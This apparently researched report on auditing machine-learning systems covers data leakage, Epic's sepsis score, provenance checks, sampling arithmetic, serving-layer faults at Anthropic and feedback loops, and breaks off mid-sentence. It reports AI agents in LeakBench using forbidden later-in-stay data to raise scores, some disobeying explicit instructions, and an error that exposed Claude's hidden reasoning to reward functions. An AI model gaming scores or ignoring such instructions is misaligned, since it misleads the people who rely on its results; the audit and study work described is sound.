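The figure of 294 papers is a minimum, since most of the reviews examined only the papers and not the code. It also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the papers weren't a random sample. More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, a 2025 review, checked 45 surgical AI studies for leakage and found only 26.7% free of any potential source of it.

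The types differ greatly in how much they matter. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced one fault at a time into otherwise correct tests on 2,047 public datasets and measured how far each raised the AUC:

| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Using the test data when rescaling or otherwise preparing the inputs | 0.005 or less |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
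| Splitting the data at random when conditions change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing among several models by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten runs that differ only by chance | 0.045 |

Duplicated records could raise the test score by more than 0.07 in extreme cases, especially with models that can memorise individual rows. Rescaling matters least, though textbooks give it the most attention. An auditor with little time should look for duplicates and find out how often the team consulted the test scores. Picking the luckiest run no longer raises the score at about 5,000 rows, so it is mainly a worry with small datasets. The figure for random splits comes from only 14 datasets. None of the experiments tested the effect of giving the model a forbidden input, such as the repayment letter, and that mistake can do far more damage.

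AI agents that build models can make that mistake by themselves. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build models that predict deaths in hospital from what is known at admission. The data also included facts from later in the stay, such as its length. Agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra used these later facts in all ten of their runs, but in none of ten when told to use only what was known at admission. Two older models disobeyed that instruction in nine and four of ten runs, while a Claude model avoided the later facts even without it. A simple program that kept whichever inputs raised the score also chose the later facts, so the cause is the pressure to score well, not something peculiar to language models.

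The later facts barely raised the AUC in these tests, so an auditor can't rely on a suspiciously high AUC as a warning. They had a much larger effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alerts are correct. For one model on invented patient data, that area was 0.45 with the later facts and 0.27 without them.

### What went wrong with Epic's sepsis score

The first version of Epic's sepsis score shows how labels and inputs can mislead a developer and its customers. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, well below Epic's own figures.

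Part of the gap came from the labels. Healthcare Innovation reported that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis, which was not the usual practice. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point, but not when it began. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

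The inputs were a more serious problem, because they included antibiotic orders from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered at the University of Michigan, in 77,582 hospital stays. They calculated the score's performance three times, each time ignoring more of the later scores:

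| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the score mostly identified patients whom clinicians were already testing or treating. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspected that some of the inputs reflected clinicians' belief that a patient might have sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

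Unlike the repayment letter, an antibiotic order is available to the model in use, but by then a doctor already suspects sepsis. Some of the fall in AUC could also arise because less information is available early in a patient's stay. Epic replied that organisations with different workflows had studied the same score and published evidence that it helped patients. An alert might speed up treatment for a patient whom a doctor already suspects has sepsis, but it would not be an early warning.

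Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Tuttle and colleagues report that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies.

Epic's second version addressed these problems, and this time the developer's figures were accurate. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, in line with what Wong and colleagues found at their four health systems. The first version's AUC on the same patients was only 0.65 to 0.84. The second version also performed well when they tested it on scores from before clinicians acted.

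The labels are still imperfect. Wong and colleagues note that their definition of sepsis, which is similar to the one used to train the second version, does not fully match the judgment of doctors who read the whole chart. The good results therefore can't reveal cases that both definitions miss.

### The checks, in order

An auditor should start with provenance records, which list where each column came from, who collected it and why, its units, and any later changes. People who know the source should confirm these records, because an engineer can describe a column accurately without knowing, for example, that small employers report quarterly. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a guide written with Swedish companies and public agencies, treats this kind of record as essential wherever an organisation may have to defend its decisions to a regulator.

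Good provenance records also make it possible to test for leakage automatically. Bao and colleagues mark each input 1 if it exists by the time of the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. An input that engineers calculate from others takes the lowest mark among its sources:

mark of a calculated input = lowest mark among its sources

Suppose the city combines declared income (1), reported pay (1) and the date of the repayment letter (0) into a "consistency score". The score gets a 0 because the letter has a 0, and the city must remove it or recalculate it without the letter. An input with no documented source fails automatically. A filter that searched for suspicious column names would miss the consistency score, and such a filter failed in the LeakBench tests when the researchers disguised the names. But the marks are only as reliable as the records behind them, and outside clinical experts have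 not yet checked the marks in LeakBench.

The next checks are schema tests and distribution tests, which engineers can run on every new batch of data. A schema test checks each value against a fixed rule, for example that pay is a number and never negative. A distribution test compares a whole column with an earlier version of it. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2022) explains why neither is enough. Schema tests catch gross errors but miss subtler ones. Distribution tests raise too many alarms, because a pipeline may have thousands of columns and even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a very large dataset.

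Neither check would catch the switch from monthly to weekly pay. £369 is a possible wage, and if everybody earns £1,600 a month and the switch affects 2% of claimants, average reported pay falls by only about £25, or 1.5%, which looks like ordinary variation. The engineers would do better to run the test separately for each employer, because reported pay would drop by 77% overnight at any employer that switched.

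The auditor should then have experts relabel a sample of rows. The overall error rate can be low even when the rate among the rare cases that matter most is high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 investigated claims really broke the rules. Caseworkers find all 50 but also wrongly mark 2% of the other 950, which is 19 claims. Then 98% of the labels are right, yet 19 of the 69 "rules broken" labels, or 28%, are wrong. A random sample of 100 rows would include only about seven of those 69 labels. The auditor should instead draw perhaps 50 rows with each label, then adjust for each label's share of the full dataset.

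The experts should work separately and without seeing the original label. If they often disagree, the labelling rules are probably unclear, and hiring more careful caseworkers will not help. The experts also need to know the subject. It took patrollers to notice that the poaching data left out most attacks. Relabelling can't show whether the label was the right target, so that needs a separate check.

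After that, the auditor should repeat the team's test with a time-ordered split, training the model on older records and testing it on newer ones. The city might train on claims from 2022 to 2024 and test on claims from 2025, keeping all of a household's claims on the same side of the split. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that makes such splits for biomedical data and looks for leakage in finished models. If investigations take two months, the newest claims have no decision yet, and a pipeline that records "no decision" as "no breach" will train the model on false labels. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that delays can also vary between groups, so the false labels may be concentrated in one district.

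The provenance marks catch the repayment letter, but a time-ordered split does not, because the column is full in both the old and the new records. Neither check would catch the antibiotic orders in the sepsis score, because they were in the record before the score used them. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in doctors' notes, which often mention plans to send a patient home well before the formal discharge and so pass a filter based on dates. To find this kind of leak, the auditor has to count only predictions made before a person had begun to act, as Kamran and colleagues did.

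The last check is to trace perhaps 20 predictions back to their source rows, including some chosen at random, some with very high scores and some that claimants successfully appealed. For each one, the auditor lists the model's inputs, finds the original payslips and forms, and works out by hand what the inputs should have been. This tests every step together, so it can expose a bad join or a changed unit that nobody thought to write a rule for. The check only works if the pipeline saves the inputs and outputs of each step, as Shankar and Parameswaran recommend. If staff cannot trace a prediction, the auditor should report that as a fault too. Tracing live predictions can also find faults that arise after training.

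### How many records to read

Twenty traces will find a common fault but probably not a rare one. If a share p of the records has a fault, and the auditor reads n records chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When Anthropic trains its Claude models by reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each episode, or attempt at a task. The company intended to keep the reasoning that a model writes before its answer hidden from this function. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error exposed that reasoning to the function in about 8% of the episodes that trained Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

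Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning) argues that somebody who read 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the error. The formula supports this. It also shows why an earlier and separate fault in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, would have been much harder to find:

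| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

If a rare fault affects a fraction p of records, an auditor needs to read roughly 3/p randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If the auditor reads 100 records and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%.

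The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight. If the reader notices only half of the faulty episodes, the effective rate falls from 8% to 4%, and reading 100 episodes still gives a 98% chance of noticing at least one. But a reader who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent won't notice the fault, however many episodes they read. Anthropic did check its training tasks in advance and fixed many faults, but it was looking for rewards that a model could exploit and rewards that did not match the instructions.

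The auditor can find rare faults with far less reading by sampling where they are likely to cluster. The rarer fault in Opus 4.6 occurred mostly near the end of training. Suppose a run has a million episodes and 100 are faulty, all among the last 10,000. The rate is 0.01% overall but 1% in the last 10,000, so reading about 300 of those would give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty episode. The larger error occurred only in office work, a small set of science and mathematics problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer's screen. Reading a few episodes from every type of task would have revealed it even if those types had been rare. The auditor can also do this before training starts, when there is no full run to sample from.

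Redwood Research suggests a test that a program can run on 30,000 episodes without a human reader. For each episode, the program changes only the text that the reward function should not see, then scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than it does when the program rescores an unchanged episode, the function is using the forbidden text. The test would miss a function that receives the text but ignores it in the sampled cases, so somebody should still read some of the inputs. The city could run the same test by changing the date of the repayment letter on copies of old claims and checking whether the scores change.

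Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken one person about two weeks. These estimates are an outsider's guesses, and so is Redwood's suggestion that many teams built training tasks separately and nobody had the job of checking them all. An auditor can find out whether anyone has that job by asking who reads the samples, what they look for and what they last found.

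## Auditing the software that delivers the model to users

A model that passed every check on its training can later give users worse answers, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Engineers keep altering the serving layer around it to make the product faster, cheaper or easier to use, and any of those changes can reduce the quality of the answers.

### Outages at Google and hidden debt

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. It classifies the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the difficulty of making many computers work together. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning.

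*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures were not inherent to ML. Typical causes were scheduling errors and programs that joined data incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production*, by McGlohon at Google, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30%, compared with the 38% implied by the course notes. Some outages were probably hard to classify, but most were not inherent to ML on either figure.

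The study covers a single pipeline and includes only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. More recent figures also leave out failures that nobody noticed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and most of those were timeouts or shortages of computing resources. Automatic monitors caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but most incidents produced a standard server error, which is easy to detect. A server that returns a fluent but worse answer produces no error, so records like these will contain few such cases.

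*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why these faults build up. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut taken today creates later. In machine learning, much of it stays hidden because it lies in the connections between parts rather than in any one piece of code. The paper estimates that a mature system may be 5% machine learning code and 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the machine learning code. It also gives the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a model has learned to allow for an input that has been slightly wrong for years, its predictions get worse when another team corrects that input.

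Settings add to the debt because they can outnumber the lines of code and engineers often treat them as an afterthought. Old code that nobody removes adds to it too, and obsolete experimental code was apparently why the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes. The paper relies on its authors' experience and offers no way to measure the debt, but ten years later Anthropic described a fault that closely matches the paper's account.

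### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude got worse for reasons outside the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when the problems were in the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and in two related products.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | What users could notice |
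|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | Poor answers that came and went |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
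| Cache fault | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

The misrouting began while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read very long inputs. An error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across machines, and the share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

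The corrupted output came from a misconfigured speed optimization on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to characters that made no sense in context.

The compiler fault is the one Sculley and colleagues might have predicted. To write each word or part of a word, the software calculates a probability for every candidate and picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely candidate, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did could depend on which operations ran before it, and even on whether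 an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

The trouble in 2026 began when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

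The cache fault was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. It also stores processed text in a temporary cache so that the next request needs less computation, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. Engineers meant the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted. The deletions also made the cache useless for later requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

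The length limit was a system prompt instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. After users complained, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Why users noticed first

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmarks did not capture what users were reporting. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not at first connect the increase to a load-balancing change that looked routine.

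In 2026 many of the company's staff used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the cache fault hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. It had no effect until a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that opened a fresh session could not trigger the fault. The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow.

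InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) overstates the tests' failure when it concludes that Anthropic's tests and staff use caught none of the 2026 problems. In the case of the effort setting, the tests did show a small loss of quality, and Anthropic accepted it. The company needed to know how much quality its users would give up for speed, which it could have learned by asking them but not by running a larger test.

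These are the company's own accounts, and some users distrusted them. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cut the stored reasoning to save money and used waiting time as an excuse. An auditor could check this by reading what the engineers wrote when they proposed the change. Some outside evidence about the symptoms comes from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had gone from researching before it edited to editing first, and that it reasoned less. That fits the faults Anthropic described, although the company's account does not confirm all of her analysis.

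Complaints do not always point to a fault of this size. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent in October 2025 and found several small causes but no single large one. The causes included some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting the agent to more tools, which OpenAI advises against. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) makes the same point with an invented yarn shop, whose recommendations turn strange because warm weather has changed which yarn customers want and a supplier has run out of that yarn. A rise in complaints is a reason to run a test large enough to give a clear result.

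### How large a test has to be

Suppose engineers mark each answer right or wrong, and the old version passes a share p of the questions. They want an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each version then needs about this many independent questions:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 2.8² ÷ d²

The term p × (1 − p) reflects how much the results vary by luck. The 2.8 is the sum of two values from the bell curve, 1.96 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the chance of detection. Because d is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions.

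The next table uses an invented pass rate of 70% and assumes that sending a request to the wrong server lowers it by 20 percentage points. Anthropic has not published the real drop.

| What the engineers test | Drop in the pass rate | Questions for each version |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, when a fault costs every request 3 points | 3 points | 3,700 |
| All traffic, when 16% of requests go to the wrong server | 3.2 points | 3,200 |
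| All traffic, when 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server | 0.16 points | 1.3 million |
| Only the requests that go to the wrong server | 20 points | 82 |

With 0.8% of requests misrouted, almost all of the 1.3 million questions would go to healthy servers and add only noise. No practical benchmark of overall quality could have found the misrouting in early August, but a small test aimed at the affected servers would have.

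The engineers would not have known in advance which servers to suspect, so they would have had to test each group separately, which raises the risk of false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Cutting the risk for each group to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%, but increases the number of questions needed per group from 82 to about 140. Testing two versions on each of the ten groups then takes 2,800 answers in total, compared with 2.6 million for the overall test.

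Engineers can detect a drop in quality with fewer questions if they give both versions the same ones and compare the answers one at a time. Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 670. If the two results are treated as separate samples, a drop that large would happen by luck about 7% of the time. Now suppose that 65 answers went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If the change were harmless, each of these 100 answers would be equally likely to change in either direction, and 65 or more would go from right to wrong less than 0.2% of the time, so the same 30-question drop is now strong evidence that the new version is worse.

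Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend this method, which is based on McNemar's 1947 statistical test. They calculate that treating the two scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, and they confirmed drops as small as 0.3%. Questions that both versions always get right or always get wrong do not affect the test result, and the team cut one benchmark almost in half by removing questions that were unlikely to flip. Flips alone do not prove a fault, because tiny rounding errors can add up and make an unchanged model answer the same question differently on different hardware.

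The number of questions for a paired test is roughly:

n = share of answers that flip × 2.8² ÷ d²

If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, pairing cuts the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point drop from 3,700 to about 870. Detecting the 0.16-point drop still takes about 306,000. Pairing is therefore most useful for finding a fault that affects everybody slightly, such as the length limit, while finding one that affects few people badly requires testing each part of the traffic separately.

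### Testing what users really get

An auditor should ask for tests that pass through the public product as a user's request does, including its routing, prompts and caches. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. Many organisations do much less. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine learning practitioners did not monitor how their model performed in use.

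The engineers should break the results down by server group, hardware, product version, default setting and length of conversation. They also need tests that copy awkward user habits, such as leaving a session for an hour and coming back. The list of hazards is a good source of such habits.

The check is easier for a simple model such as the city's housing benefit tool, which should give the same stored claim the same score every night, apart from negligible rounding. The city can run 200 stored claims through the live software daily and investigate any score that changes, without using statistics. The check is harder for language models because a different answer may be just as good. Murphy and Underwood give the example of a test that asks how many legs humans have and expects "two". A more careful model might add that some people have one or none, and the test would mark it as faulty.

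Customers and regulators can also monitor these services from outside. Some services return the model's probabilities along with its text, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use them to detect unannounced changes. A program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and tests whether the average probabilities have changed since the last check. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

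The method can show that something changed but not whether the answers got worse. Only 23% of the accessible services on one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. Its one-letter prompt would also miss the cache fault, which occurred only in long conversations. It is best used as a cheap check, followed by a proper test of quality when it detects a change.

Engineers should also test prompts separately by removing one line at a time and rerunning the evaluation. Anthropic found the effect of the length limit this way and now runs this test for changes to Claude Code's prompt. The limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so engineers should start from the finished prompt, as with reward signals, and sometimes remove related lines together. At 870 paired questions per line, testing a 40-line prompt takes about 35,000 answers. Removing whole blocks first, then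 splitting only the blocks whose removal changes the results, would take fewer.

Staff should use the same version as the public. Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards this after their investigations. It would have made staff more likely to encounter the cache fault. But it is a weak check on settings such as effort, because people who build a product know which defaults to change.

### Releasing changes slowly and undoing them

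Google's *Appendix C*, an analysis of thousands of outages across the company from 2010 to 2017, finds that 37% began with the release of new software and 31% with the release of new settings. Many companies therefore use canary releases, which deliver a change to a small group of users first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong.

Canary releases did not prevent the 2025 faults. Murphy and Underwood explain why canary releases work less well for machine learning. A model's results depend heavily on what users ask, which varies over time, so engineers may need to wait a long time for a clear result. Several models often run at once and influence one another, so there is no stable version to compare against. An A/B test accounts for changes in what users ask, because both versions run over the same days, but it does not always account for models influencing one another.

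The auditor should check how long each stage lasts and what the engineers look at before widening the release. A canary that ran for 50 minutes could not have revealed a fault that begins after an hour of idleness. Routine changes to settings and routing need the same treatment as new software, since the worst misrouting followed one such change.

Undoing a change is usually easier in the serving layer than in the model. Building a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars, whereas an old prompt or routing rule is still on file. Even so, the lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days and the misrouting for at least 30, because it took that long to find the cause or decide to act. Engineers also need to know what else depends on a change before they undo it, because if the change fixed a fault, the fault will return.

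An auditor can ask staff to reverse a harmless change, time them, and then check from a user's account that the old version has returned. InfoQ reports that one user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

### A change log beside the complaints

To find the change that caused a problem, staff need a single log of changes to everything that can affect an answer, including prompts, default settings, routing, caches, compilers and experiments, as well as the model. Each entry should give the time, the reason, the share of traffic affected and the way to undo the change. Without this log, people can learn little about the system from the model's name. Murphy and Underwood point out that a provider could change the system behind the name "GPT-4o" between 16:18 and 18:16 on the same day.

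User complaints should be kept with the log and labelled with the version and server that handled the request. Tibo describes how OpenAI rebuilt its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware. They then sorted more than 100 reports a day. The team also removed over 60 feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users. Sixty on-off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

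The auditor can test the log by picking a past surge in complaints and asking for every change made in the two days before it. For 29 August 2025, the list should include the load-balancing change. If staff need a week to compile the list, the log would be little help during a real fault.

### The cost in speed and privacy

Companies make many of these changes to save time or money, so they have reason to resist checks that require both. If a programming task costs a dollar to run and mark, an unpaired test for a 3-point drop costs about $7,400 and a paired one about $1,700. Holding changes back also delays good ones, including repairs. A company that held every change for a week would have left users with the cache fault for a week longer.

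A fair compromise is to match the delay to the risk. Anthropic now reserves its longer waiting periods, wider evaluations and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. This rule depends on somebody recognising such a change, and nobody recognised that the load-balancing change was one. It would be safer to run the small test of each server group after every change, and keep the long waits for changes to prompts, effort and what the model can see of the conversation. Reversing a recent change should need no waiting period.

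Engineers investigating why answers have got worse want to read real conversations, but these may contain medical details or a company's secret code. Anthropic says its privacy controls kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults, especially when users had not sent them in as feedback. Loosening the controls for everyone would be a poor solution, because much of the work can be done without private data, for example by sending test questions through the live system or counting errors by server.

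For the cases that remain, Underwood sets out rules that an auditor can check. Engineers have no access to user data by default, and privacy experts approve any routine request in advance. In an emergency, engineers can see the data immediately, but the system logs what they open and the experts review it afterwards. Staff remove identifying details wherever they can. The auditor should read a sample of the emergency entries and check whether a test on the live system could have answered the same question.

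## Testing whether the system distorts its own future data

Even with sound data and faultless software, the city's benefit tool could distort the records that the city will use to retrain it. Caseworkers review only the claims that the tool flags, so the city learns almost nothing about fraud in the rest. This is a feedback loop, which a system can create by determining what people observe, changing what they do, or producing text that a later model learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects may not appear until a system has been in use for some time, so a test before launch can easily miss them.

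### When patrols decide which crimes enter the records

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either would find one crime a day. Past records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, perhaps because police used to visit North more often. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and they record only the crimes it finds.

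| Day | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,060 | 40 | 96% |

The gap grows by one crime a day, without limit. Nothing in the records looks wrong, because the software predicts crime in North and the patrol finds it there. Every prediction would be correct when tested on the newest records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a less extreme rule, modelled as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Under this rule, North gets 60% of the patrols at first instead of all of them.

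If the two districts have equal crime, North's share of the records doesn't tend to grow, but nothing pulls it back towards 50% either. It settles at a random level that averages 60%, the share it started with. That level varies widely when there are few records at the start. If the urn starts with six balls for North and four for the other district, North's share will settle between 30% and 86% in 95% of cases.

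If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols, but too slowly for any city to reach that point. For example, if a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, patrols in proportion to actual crime would give the second district 52%, but its share moves towards 100%. If each district starts with 50 records, then under this model, ignoring chance variation, the second district's share reaches 60% after about 7,200 records and 75% after nearly 12 million. Sending every patrol to the top-ranked places is much more dangerous than sending patrols in proportion to the records.

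The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard new records more often in the district that gets more patrols:

chance of keeping a record = 1 − the district's share of patrols

When the split is 60 to 40, the police keep 40% of the crimes they find in North and 60% of those they find in South. North then adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 records a day, and South adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two areas have equal crime and now add new records at the same rate, so North's share drifts back towards half.

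This works only if both districts get some patrols. Under the rule in the table, nobody ever visits South, so there are no records from South to keep. Reports from residents also help, since people call the police regardless of where the patrol is, but Ensign and colleagues find that reports weaken the loop without removing it. Reports also have their own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which software trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots where victims were less likely to report crime, whatever the true crime rate.

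### When a prediction changes the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its theory, the data depend on which model an organisation uses, whereas ordinary machine learning theory assumes that the data stay the same.

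They illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose that if a bank charged everyone the same interest rate, 60% of one group of applicants would default and 40% of another group of equal size. The bank instead charges more to the group it predicts is riskier. Each point of predicted default above 50% raises a group's actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The first model learns from old records and predicts 60% for the riskier group, but 62% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 62%, and 62.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome meet at 62.5%.

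Perdomo and colleagues call that model stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They define the best model as the one with the lowest average error on the data it produces, and here that is a different model. It predicts a 66.7% default rate for the riskier group, of whom 63.3% default. Its predictions are off by more than three points, but it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict. "Best" refers only to prediction, and borrowers in the riskier group would be better off without either model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable model can even be the worst possible model by the same measure.

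Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable model if the data react weakly enough:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities, γ and β, describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ and so has one lowest point. It must also be smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. Each round of retraining then moves the model at most εβ ÷ γ times as far as the round before. In the loan example, each step is a fifth of the previous one.

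Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on one model. Suppose a navigation app predicts which of two roads will be clear, and every driver takes that road. It jams, so the app retrains on the day's traffic and recommends the other road, which jams the next day. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one condition fails. Neural networks generally don't meet the first condition, because their loss has many low points. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't account for habits that people form slowly.

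The stable model in the loan example should worry an auditor because it looks perfect. It predicts that 62.5% will default and 62.5% do, even though the bank has caused 2.5 extra defaults for every 100 people in the riskier group. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this happens in medicine, where a model can keep its measured performance while its use harms patients. A useful model, by contrast, can seem to have overstated the risk, as a care programme's score would if the programme kept its patients well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes doctors who prevent dangerously low blood pressure by acting on a warning of it. If the hospital retrains on those records, the new model may stop giving the warnings that kept such patients safe.

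### When a model learns from its own answers

Language models can also distort future training data, because developers often train new models on text that earlier ones wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI used a reward signal in training to encourage its playful style. The signal also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures, much as users' approval had favoured flattery. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

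The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore:

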